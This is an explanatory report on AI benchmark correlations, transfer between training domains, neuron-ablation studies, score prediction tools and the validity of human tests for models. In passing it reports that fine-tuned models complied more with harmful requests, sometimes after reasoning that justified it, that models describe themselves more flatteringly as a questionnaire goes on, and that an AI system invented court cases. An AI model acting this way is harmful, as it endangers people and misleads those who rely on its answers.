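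In the contingent world there is no general ability, and each score depends on how much the developer spent on that skill. Rich developers spend more on every skill than poor ones. If total budget contributes three times as much variance to scores as how developers divide it, any two tests again correlate 0.75, close to the median of 0.73 in Epoch AI's data. An analyst with only the scores would extract the same general factor in either world. Release dates can have the same effect as budgets.

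Developers' spending is a better clue. Anthropic concentrated on coding, and the Claude models in Epoch AI's analysis were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence for the contingent world. Developers also spend heavily on specialized training material, such as simulations in which a model practices one industry's tasks. They would have less reason to do this if any good training improved every ability. But practicing those tasks might also improve other abilities, so the spending doesn't settle the question.

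A more direct test would use a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer had trained for. If scores on it still rose and fell with models' general level, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still treats the cause of the correlations as unknown, but it describes two relevant results. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, although developers probably never trained them on it. Models also write large programs from scratch nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. So models can do more than developers specifically trained them to do, at least when the new task resembles familiar ones.

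### Giving every model the same preparation

Benchmarks may rank models similarly or differently partly because some models have had more practice for them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies what happens when developers use their knowledge of the tests to choose training data. A developer might add practice questions in the same format, or choose the mix of texts that gives the best benchmark scores. This is more like teaching pupils exam technique than training on the actual test questions, which would be cheating.

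The study compared 56 models on two benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics. Models from after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher on general knowledge, and 19 points higher on mathematics, than older models trained with the same amount of computation. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark.

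The researchers also created such a lead themselves by giving copies of older models a round of the extra training. The copies scored 9 and 22 points higher than the originals, but the lead disappeared once the originals received the extra training too. Memorized answers probably don't explain the newer models' advantage, because on two other benchmarks newer models had no clear lead in the usual format but a large one when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice.

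Preparation of this kind could raise or lower the correlation between benchmarks. If developers have prepared newer models for every test and older ones for none, the newer models will do better on all of them. If one developer has prepared its model for mathematics and another for reading, the two benchmarks will rank the models differently.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured the overall effect with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice tests of language, common sense, science, medicine or mathematics. They first ranked the models as released. Then they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, training it a little further on practice questions from that benchmark. This made 61 × 24 = 1,464 copies. Finally, they ranked the models again on questions they had held back.

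They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.52 for the models as released, which means two benchmarks ranked about 76 percent of model pairs in the same order. After the equal preparation, it averaged 0.76, or 88 percent agreement. Tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A test of open-ended factual questions had hardly agreed with the others, but its tau rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

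Tau is usually lower than an ordinary correlation, so the original agreement, which Zhang and colleagues call modest, may be stronger than it looks. If scores follow bell curves, a tau of 0.52 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.73, and 0.76 to about 0.93. The first principal component's share of the variation rose from 70 to 86 percent, so one number per model came close to reproducing the whole table of scores. Among the 26 models from Alibaba's Qwen family, it rose from 74 to 93 percent.

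This agreement partly reflects differences between the models that existed before the practice. The researchers measured how well each model predicted the words of articles written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. Among models not trained to follow instructions, rankings on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed with the later benchmark rankings at an average tau of 0.78. For these models, general skill at predicting text therefore indicated how well they would do on tests of medicine or common sense after practice.

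However, the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Such a wide range of sizes raises correlations, and none of the models was close to the most capable ones of 2026. The Qwen models probably also had similar training data, which leaves size as the main difference between them. The researchers excluded six benchmarks for reasons such as more than a fifth of the models not improving with fine-tuning, and some of these benchmarks might have correlated less with the rest.

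The study measures a model's potential, meaning how well it can perform after fine-tuning. A company needs to know this if it plans to fine-tune a model for its own work. The original rankings are more relevant to someone who uses a model as released, because its uneven preparation still affects its performance. Many commercial models can't be included in the second ranking because their developers don't let outsiders fine-tune them easily.

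The result shows that uneven preparation had been hiding agreement between benchmarks. This counts against a purely contingent world, in which benchmarks should have little connection once every model has had the same practice. But the scores would also reduce to one number if many separate abilities each improved with the amount of computation. Zhang writes in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* that the nature of the dominant factor remains open. The study also can't show whether learning one task helps with another, because each copy of a model took only the benchmark it had practiced for.

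### Does training in one domain improve the others?

Researchers study that question with transfer experiments. They usually train a model further in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is correct.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tried both methods on the same Qwen model, using only mathematics problems. These are some of the scores, in percent:

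| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
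| Detecting false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised every score, while imitation raised the scores for mathematics, science and planning and lowered the rest. Some of these changes probably have little to do with ability. Detecting false statements is a yes-or-no task, so guessing should give about 50 percent. A model that scores 2.3 percent has most likely stopped answering in the expected form.

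*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) includes one comparison that avoids this problem. A small model learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and then took a test of school mathematics. Its answers on that test were already in the right form before training. It scored 83 percent before training, 82 percent after imitation alone and 88 percent with reinforcement learning. The gain is real but small, and both tasks are mathematical.

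Imitation may have failed in the 2025 study because the training was too short. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a similar model once on about 20,000 worked solutions and found the same weak transfer. They then continued training for a total of eight passes. Scores in several other subjects fell at first, then recovered and ended higher than before training.

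They also varied which solutions the model imitated. One set included the long reasoning that led to the answer, with its false starts and checks, and another gave only a tidy final explanation. A third set came from a simple arithmetic game and also included the reasoning.

| Test | Before training | Mathematics with reasoning | Mathematics without reasoning | Arithmetic game with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
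| Competition mathematics | 14.7 | 66.0 | 17.0 | 41.7 |
| Programming | 37.5 | 55.1 | 40.3 | 43.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 44.1 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 53.0 |
| Following instructions | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 61.3 |

Practice at an arithmetic game improved science scores by 9 points, more than twice the gain from varied mathematics problems without the reasoning. Training on programming problems raised the competition mathematics score to 60.3, almost as high as mathematics training did. The model seems to have learned general habits, such as checking its work and abandoning an approach that isn't working. Researchers have mostly failed to find this kind of far transfer in people who practiced working memory or chess.

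Weaker models gained little or got worse after the same training, and tended to copy the length of the solutions but not the useful habits in them. Models also became more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after generating reasoning that justified it.

Later studies have weakened the contrast between the two training methods. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that training models to imitate a suitable mix of solutions transferred at least as well as reinforcement learning when both used the same number of samples. It is less clear what the models gain from training. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which training on just ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning scores. Ten faulty examples can't teach much reasoning, so they probably led the model to use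 abilities it already had.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to two Qwen models in six domains, with 3,000 problems from each. The models improved at mathematics, coding and science even when the training came from another domain. They improved little at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, or answering questions about tables unless they practiced that type of task.

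The difference is clearest on logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on all six domains, and it scored 39 percent on puzzles whose clues fix the position of every item in a grid. Other researchers had trained two models from the same starting point, mainly on mathematics, and these scored 1 percent or less. A user who judged these two models' logic by their mathematics would have badly overestimated it.

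Cheng and colleagues suggest that models see so much mathematics, code and science in their original training that almost any further practice brings out what they already know. They cite experiments in which even random rewards improved models' mathematics, especially in Qwen models. Random rewards can't teach a skill that mathematics shares with other subjects. When practice in logic raises a mathematics score, it may likewise be bringing out existing knowledge rather than strengthening an ability that both subjects use.

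Harder tasks also benefited less from training in other domains. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained only on the harder mathematics problems scored 5.9 points higher on competition mathematics than one trained on a mixture, but 9.2 points lower on basic programming.

Two other studies found similar asymmetries in how training in one domain affects another. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a newer and smaller Qwen model gained about 20 points on a mathematics test whichever of four domains it trained on, while its logic and puzzle scores each improved mainly with training in the same domain. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training on mathematics problems with training on ordinary chat requests, for which another model scored the answers. Training on chat requests improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as mathematics training did, but training that rewarded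 only checkable answers helped much less with open-ended tasks.

These results don't fit either of Epoch AI's worlds. Practice at mathematics didn't improve scores on logic puzzles, though it should have in a purely deep world. Practice at an arithmetic game did improve science scores, which shouldn't happen in a purely contingent world. Most of the experiments used small models from one family, so the results may not apply to the largest systems.

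### Can researchers disable one ability and spare the rest?

Researchers can look for dissociations in a language model by disabling some of its neurons, the simple units that each pass a number to other units.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (*The LLM Language Network*, 2025) borrowed a method from brain imaging to choose which units to disable. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of meaningless words and picked out the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. In ten models, disabling the top 1 percent of these units severely damaged language abilities. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", one model only repeated "fool". Disabling the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect.

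This shows that the units matter for language, but not that other abilities survive without them, since a model that produces gibberish can't state the answer to a mathematics problem either. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also objects that setting a unit's activity to zero can put the whole network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so the damage may be much greater than the unit's usual role would suggest.

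The method also works poorly for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialized units for reasoning in only three models, and for understanding other people's thoughts in only four. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 16 models. Disabling the units that were most active during a task did no more harm than disabling random ones, so a unit can be very active during a task without contributing much to it. Units selected with arithmetic problems even mattered more for social reasoning than units selected with social stories.

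Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that affect the answer. They used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron counted as important if its activity differed between the two problems and the difference pushed the model toward the right answer. For each of 46 tasks, they took the most important 0.1 percent of neurons and replaced their activity with the activity from the other problem in the pair. They then measured the loss of accuracy on every other task, averaged over six large models:

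| Neurons disrupted | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

On average, the losses were about ten times as large within a domain as outside it. Setting the neurons to zero gave similar results, so the results don't depend on one way of disrupting a network. GPT-2, an early model that could not do the reasoning tasks, had separate neurons for language but not for the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the divisions appear as models become able to do the tasks, much as Karmiloff-Smith proposed for children.

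However, the method overlooks neurons that behave identically in both problems of a pair. A neuron that detects addition would respond the same way to 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so the method would not count it as important even if the model could not add without it. The method could therefore miss a large part of the model that many abilities share. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found such a shared part in multilingual models. Damage to this core disrupted every language, while damage to smaller, specialized parts mostly affected one.

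Even for a division as simple as the one between two languages, the choice of method can change the result. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) examined neurons selective for Chinese and for English in 17 models. Disabling the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but in only five did disabling the English neurons also hurt English more than Chinese, completing the double dissociation. Which language the researchers could isolate, and how cleanly, depended on how they defined a neuron's importance.

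Other researchers have tried to reproduce particular kinds of aphasia. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a guided search for damage that would cause a chosen language disorder, such as broken grammar or fluent nonsense. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models. But such a search is like screening many patients for the most uneven case, so it reveals little about how separable the abilities usually are. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that damaged models also differed from human patients in how many symptoms they had and which ones occurred together.

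### How the causes compare with those in people

Tests may correlate in people because they draw on overlapping parts of the mind. In AI, shared training data might make scores correlate, but only if some models learn more from it than others. Most general-purpose models learn from much the same web text, and one page can contain arithmetic, history and grammar, so a model that learns more from that text could score higher in all three. If every model learned it equally well, the text couldn't make their scores differ, and so couldn't produce a correlation.

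Scale is one reason AI systems' scores correlate. A model with more parameters, or one that trains for longer, can learn more of everything, so scale is a common cause of different abilities, as nutrition is in people. A larger model might have more neurons for language and more for physical reasoning, so the separable neurons Han and colleagues found are compatible with the single dimension Zhang and colleagues found. But scale isn't the whole explanation, because Kearns found that scores still correlate among models of equal size.

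Mutualism has better experimental support in AI than in people. Researchers can train a model only on code and see its mathematics improve, but they can't teach a child only vocabulary for a year. However, mutualism requires abilities to help each other, and training in mathematics did little to improve models' performance on logic puzzles. Some of the transfer may also come from models using what they already knew.

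Developers can adjust a model's entire training to improve a list of test scores, and they can delay its release until all of them have risen. If separate teams improve mathematics and coding in every new model, the two scores will rise together across generations even if neither skill helps the other. Human development has no real counterpart, since schools teach many subjects but nobody adjusts a child's entire upbringing to raise a set of test scores.

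The correlation could change if it comes from these choices. If customers stopped caring about mathematics, developers could put all their effort into coding, and scores in the two subjects might stop rising together within a few releases. Skills that nobody measures or pays for could already be lagging behind. Epoch AI expects that, if the correlation does depend on developers' choices, models will keep improving across the board only as long as developers can afford to work on each ability.

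## How well do a few test scores predict an AI system's other scores?

Developers now publish results on 40 or more benchmarks when they release a model, and running them can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Because AI models' scores correlate, whatever the cause, a few scores might predict the rest. A developer or customer could then skip most of the tests and still know roughly how well a model would do. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a tool called BenchPress to make these predictions from their table of published scores.

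### How BenchPress fills the gaps

The table described earlier covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but most of its cells are empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with scores from at least eight models. They also kept only one version of each model and each benchmark, because near-copies would make prediction too easy.

BenchPress first converts each percentage score s to its logit, log(s / (100 − s)). On an easy test, most good models score close to 100, and the logit spreads them out. Going from 50 to 55 percent adds 0.20 to the logit, while going from 90 to 95 percent adds 0.75, because the model now makes half as many mistakes. BenchPress then measures how many standard deviations each logit is above or below the benchmark's average, and fits this formula to the known scores:

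predicted score = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

A model's offset is how far its known scores are above or below the average. The numbers a₁ and a₂ describe the model's particular strengths, and b₁ and b₂ describe how much those strengths raise its score on the benchmark. To find these numbers, the program holds the benchmarks' values fixed while it solves for the models' values, then does the reverse, and repeats. A penalty on large values keeps the program from overfitting to a few scores.

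Suppose the logits on a benchmark average 0, which corresponds to a score of 50 percent, and have a standard deviation of 1. If a model is usually one standard deviation above average and its particular strengths add another 0.2, its predicted logit is 1.2, which corresponds to a score of 77 percent.

To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the remaining scores in the table. The median error was 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. They also had GPT-5.5 predict the hidden scores, using five similar models as examples. Its median error was 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 without them, so it may have memorized some of the published results.

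### Predicting from five scores

A developer with a new model would want to run far fewer tests than that. To choose the most informative ones, Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with the benchmark that best predicted the others, then repeatedly added whichever one reduced the error most. The first five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions in many subjects), a competitive programming rating, MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles on colored grids). The median error was 3.93 points with these five and 4.55 with five cheaper benchmarks.

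The figure of 3.93 is too optimistic for a new model, because the researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same scores they then predicted. Similarly, if a teacher picked the five exam questions that best predicted one class's total marks, some of them would work less well for the next class. The table also included scores from models released after the one being predicted, which a developer testing a new model would not have.

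In a stricter test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each model, they used only the scores of earlier models and one, five or ten of the model's own scores, chosen at random. The median error on the remaining scores was 9.20 points with one score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

Even these figures are flattering, because they count each revealed score as a prediction with no error. Grok 3 Beta, for example, has 21 scores in the table. With ten revealed, the median of its 21 errors is the eleventh smallest, and the ten smallest are all zeros. Its reported error of 0.5 points is therefore roughly the error of the best of 11 real predictions. Half of the 27 models had 34 scores or fewer, so the effect is large for many of them. We can estimate the median error without the zeros by assuming that a typical model has 34 scores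 and that the errors follow a bell curve:

| Scores revealed | Reported median error | Rough estimate without the zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 4.83 | 6 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 5 |

Five scores still provide most of the benefit, as they do when predicting one human test from others, and going from five to ten helps much less than the published figures suggest. The median error of 3.93 has the same problem, because it includes the five chosen benchmarks. Those benchmarks account for at most 84 × 5 = 420 of the 2,604 scores, and leaving them out could raise the median error to about 5.

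An error of 5 or 6 points may not matter to a customer who only wants to know which of two models is better. In the test with half of the scores hidden, the completed table correctly ordered 92 percent of pairs of models whose true scores were at least five points apart. Including closer pairs lowered this to 84 percent. The table was worse at identifying the best models. On a typical benchmark, it found about 72 percent of those in the top tenth.

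### What a small median error hides

Some errors are much larger than the median. BenchPress has to give a range about 27 points wide for the range to contain the true score 90 percent of the time. If it predicts a score of 60, the true score could easily be 48 or 72, which might be the difference between a useless model and a good one. BenchPress can identify some of its weak predictions by checking whether different prediction methods agree and how much relevant data the table contains. The median error was 1.8 points for the 20 percent of predictions that it rated most reliable.

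Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible reasons for the errors. Benchmarks were harder to predict when models' scores on them varied widely, when few models had taken them, or when no other benchmark correlated strongly with them. Removing all the other benchmarks in the same category made no detectable difference, so predicting scores on a mathematics benchmark doesn't require other mathematics benchmarks in the table if a benchmark from another category correlates strongly with it. Predictions were worse for weak models, for models unlike any other in the table, and when the table contained only much older models. The typical error was about 40 times as large for the least predictable model as for the most predictable one.

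Most benchmarks appear to correlate strongly with at least one other. The typical benchmark correlates 0.97 with its best match, though for a set of safety tests the figure is only 0.62. But some of these correlations are based on just five models. A test of paid professional tasks correlates 0.99 with a test of web searching, which the researchers attribute to the small sample and to the same models being strongest at everything. If a benchmark were compared with 20 unrelated ones using only five models, chance alone would produce at least one correlation of 0.85 or stronger, positive or negative, about three times in four.

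The scores also come from different testing conditions. Repeating the same test can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and using different testing software can change it by more than 5, so some of BenchPress's errors come from noise in the scores. Developers reported many of the scores for their own models and may have chosen favorable settings. BenchPress therefore predicts the score someone would probably publish, which may be higher than the score an independent tester would find.

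Every hidden score in these tests was also one that somebody had chosen to publish. If developers tend to leave out embarrassing results, BenchPress could be less accurate for the missing scores than for the hidden ones, and these tests could not detect the difference. The table includes no benchmarks of robotics, speech or scientific simulators, so a model could be very bad at controlling a robot arm without affecting any of these results.

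In August 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated the test on a larger table of 129 models and 253 benchmarks, again hiding half of the scores. The median error was 4.4 points, so the method hadn't become less accurate as new models appeared. They also tried it on two independent collections of scores, and the median error was 2.9 points on each. But in one of them, guessing each benchmark's median score gave an error of 4.1 points. A small error can mean that the models had similar scores on each benchmark.

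### Predicting success on a single question

A user who can accurately predict that a model will score 80 percent on a benchmark still doesn't know which questions it will get wrong. BenchPress also can't predict scores on a benchmark that no model has taken. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tried to solve both problems by describing what each question requires. The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, but the figures below are from the 2025 preprint.

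The researchers wrote scales for 18 demands a question can make, each running from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven concern thinking skills, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, and five concern areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person to answer. A question about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for working with numbers. A nineteenth rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

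GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on these scales. On a sample of questions, its ratings correlated 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they took the questions that had no higher demand on any other scale and found the level of demand at which the model would succeed half the time. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding hundreds of hard science questions would lower its average score but leave this figure about the same. Unlike a general factor, the figure also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested.

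Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model exceeds the first, third and fourth demands but is two levels short on the second, so it will probably fail. Its strength on the third scale can't make up for its weakness on the second. Comparing averages would suggest that the model should succeed, because its abilities average 2.25 and the demands average 1.25. If a developer raised the second ability to 4, or a user rewrote the question to lower the second demand to 2, the model would have about an even chance of answering correctly.

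For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model instead of comparing the levels directly. Each program learned from the model's results on other questions to estimate the model's chance of success from the 19 ratings. The researchers compared these programs with one that used numerical summaries of the words in each question, and with a small language model trained to predict success from the question's text.

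The table shows how well each method separated questions that a model got right from those it got wrong. A value of 0.81 means that if we pick one question of each kind at random, 81 percent of the time the method gives a higher chance of success to the one the model got right. Guessing would give 0.50, as would assigning every question the model's average score. The values are averages across the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

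| Questions predicted | From demand ratings | From word summaries | From a trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings predict no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they predict better on questions from new sources. On unfamiliar benchmarks, their probabilities were also more realistic, differing from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained language model. A company could therefore be more confident in estimating how many of a thousand new questions a model would answer correctly than in predicting whether it would answer any one of them correctly.

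Predictions lost the most accuracy for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, accuracy dropped from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it dropped only from 0.88 to 0.83. This is a concern because the best current models also reason at length. The researchers attribute part of the drop to a shortage of very difficult questions. The o1 model answered 84 percent of the questions correctly, and today's models would probably do better, leaving few failures from which to learn what they find hard. The questions also contained only text, and few tested social understanding.

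Many of the demands tend to rise together, and six of the ratings predicted success about as well as the full set, so good predictions don't show that models have 18 separate abilities. The other ratings may still help explain why a model failed.

The two methods also need different information. BenchPress can make a rough prediction from five average scores, provided that other models have already taken the benchmark. It would suit a developer deciding whether to pay for another standard test. Zhou and colleagues' demand-rating method works on new questions, but it first needs the model's graded answers to thousands of others. It could help a hospital decide which questions to send to a model and which to a doctor.

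### Do intelligence-style benchmarks predict practical usefulness?

Both studies mostly predict test results, and a model that does well on tests might still be of little practical use. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that benchmarks meant to measure intelligence, such as ARC-AGI and puzzles modeled on Raven's matrices, predict practical performance poorly. They want researchers to stop asking how intelligent a model is and instead measure how well it performs across a wide range of tasks.

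Dhar and colleagues conclude that a model with a higher ARC-AGI score isn't necessarily better on LMArena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Their evidence is weak. One chart compares models' scores on two versions of ARC-AGI with their LMArena ratings, and another shows scores on answering science questions, extracting names and other details from text, and answering programmers' questions. They don't report the correlation between ARC-AGI scores and LMArena ratings, and even if it were 0.8, the two would rank about one pair of models in five in opposite orders. People on LMArena may also prefer an answer for its style, so their votes are an imperfect measure of usefulness.

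Other results suggest a closer connection between different kinds of tests. In Zhu's study, scores on tests that imitate paid work correlated with academic scores almost as strongly as with one another. BenchPress's search also selected the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles as one of its five most informative benchmarks, so scores on them help predict other test scores. These results don't show how well any of the benchmarks predicts the quality of a model's work in an actual job.

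Dhar and colleagues' recommendation to test many tasks rather than one is better supported. They present a proof that testing n tasks instead of one reduces the error in estimating a model's general performance by a factor of about √n. The proof assumes that the tasks are drawn randomly and independently from everything the model might have to do, but published benchmarks are not chosen this way. Their final formula also implies that asking more questions on the same few tasks could eventually remove all the error. This contradicts an earlier step in the proof, where part of the error depends only on the number of tasks.

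Testing a model on more tasks can improve an estimate of its overall success rate more than asking more questions from one task. Suppose a model's true success rate averages around 50 percent across tasks, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An estimate based on 100 questions from one random task is typically off by about 21 points. With 10,000 questions from the same task, the estimate is still off by 20, because the task itself may be unusually easy or hard for the model. With 100 questions from each of ten random tasks, the error falls to about 6.5 points. A company with a budget for 1,000 questions should therefore spread them across the kinds of work it wants done, rather than use them all on one kind of puzzle.

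## Does a human test mean the same thing when a machine takes it?

In 1637, René Descartes argued that a machine might equal or beat people at many tasks and still lack reason. *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge* reproduces the passage in translation. Descartes calls reason a "universal instrument" that people can use on any occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He gave two ways to tell such a machine from a person: it could not reply sensibly to everything people said to it, and it would fail at some tasks however well it did others.

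Language models can now hold ordinary conversations, so the first test no longer easily distinguishes them from people. The second is still useful because a person who does something difficult has probably used abilities that help with other tasks too, while a machine may have done it with parts that are useful for nothing else.

### What chess revealed

Strong human chess players need memory, planning and concentration, so early AI researchers expected that a strong program would need them too. In 1958 Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect.

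IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) reports that it could examine 200 million positions a second. Simon and Munakata thought it won, after losing the year before, because it had better knowledge of chess, such as when the arrangement of pawns makes a bishop more valuable. They didn't credit speed, which had only doubled. Because the machine had to consider four or five moves at each turn, doubling its speed let it look only about half a turn further ahead. They expected AI to become useful in fields such as medicine and weather forecasting too, but thought that machines would have to learn patterns for themselves because human programmers could not supply all the knowledge required.

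McDermott (1997) argued in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that the machine was unintelligent because it was so narrow. It could not recognize a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. He rejected some commentators' argument that it was unintelligent because it searched "blindly", since no single neuron in a grandmaster's brain shows any intelligence either.

Programmers had also found ways for chess programs to win without abilities that human players need. The AI pioneer John McCarthy describes several of these abilities in his review *AI as Sport* (1997). People divide a chess position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, analyze them somewhat separately, and then consider how they interact. The programs always analyzed the whole position and made up for the inefficiency with computing power. McCarthy imagined a board four times as wide. People would play almost as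 well on it as on a normal board, but the programs could not look far ahead.

Some observers lowered their opinion of chess instead. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had once compared it to composing music, but The Spokesman-Review reports that computers' progress persuaded him it was a less lofty pursuit. Chess can require broad abilities from a person and much narrower ones from a machine, so Deep Blue's success doesn't have to mean either that it was broadly intelligent or that chess is shallow.

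### What measurement invariance requires

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if it relates to the underlying ability in the same way in both. Two test-takers with equal ability must then have the same chance of each possible score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, illustrate this with a simple formula:

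score = α + λ × ability + error

Suppose an exam tests legal skill, which we measure in standard deviations from the human average. For human candidates, α is 60 and λ is 10. If we ignore error, a candidate who scores 80 is two standard deviations above average. Now suppose that AI models have seen so many past exam questions that α is 80 for them. A model that scores 80 then has only average human legal skill. If λ is still 10, we can use the scores to compare models with each other, but not with people. If λ is also much lower for models, even a large difference in skill between two models will barely change their scores.

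American bar exams, which most people must pass before they can practice law, last only a day or two. They can be this short because the candidates have all grown up among other people and spent years in school. They can remember what a client told them yesterday, and they know that a case has to exist before they can cite it. Examiners have little reason to test these basic abilities, because hardly anyone would fail. A language model may have learned to answer the exam questions without acquiring these abilities.

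Sühr and colleagues argue that publicity about AI passing the bar exam encourages misplaced trust. They mention a federal judge in Wyoming who sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had invented. The incident doesn't show how often models invent cases, but it is the kind of failure a bar exam doesn't test for.

Measurement invariance alone would not justify predicting a model's other abilities from its exam score. A calculator's perfect score on an arithmetic test accurately measures its arithmetic, but we can't use that score to predict its vocabulary. We can predict a pupil's vocabulary from an arithmetic score because the two abilities are correlated among pupils. To use a human exam in the same way for AI, we need evidence that the exam measures the same ability in models and that this ability is related to other abilities in models as it is in people.

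### Where invariance fails

The clearest failures come from personality questionnaires, many of which contain pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". *GYROval* (2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 language models and compared the answers with those of large human samples. People who agreed with one set of statements tended to disagree with the opposite set, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82, but models that agreed with one set tended to agree with the other too, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.81.

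General habits of answering, such as a tendency to agree, accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the variation among people and 81 to 90 percent of the variation among models. Models' answers can also change during a test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a finding that models' self-descriptions become more flattering as they answer more questions, by up to 1.2 standard deviations.

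This is strong evidence against reading such scores as a model's personality, but weaker evidence about ability tests, because a tendency to agree doesn't help a model solve an equation. Ability tests have other problems. Changing the order of the answer options can change a model's score, and its developers may have trained it on similar questions. According to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), developers can also work out the general solution to the tasks in a human intelligence test and build it into the software, as one programmer did in the 1960s with a program called ANALOGY. The score then partly reflects the programmer's intelligence.

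### Should AI take human tests at all?

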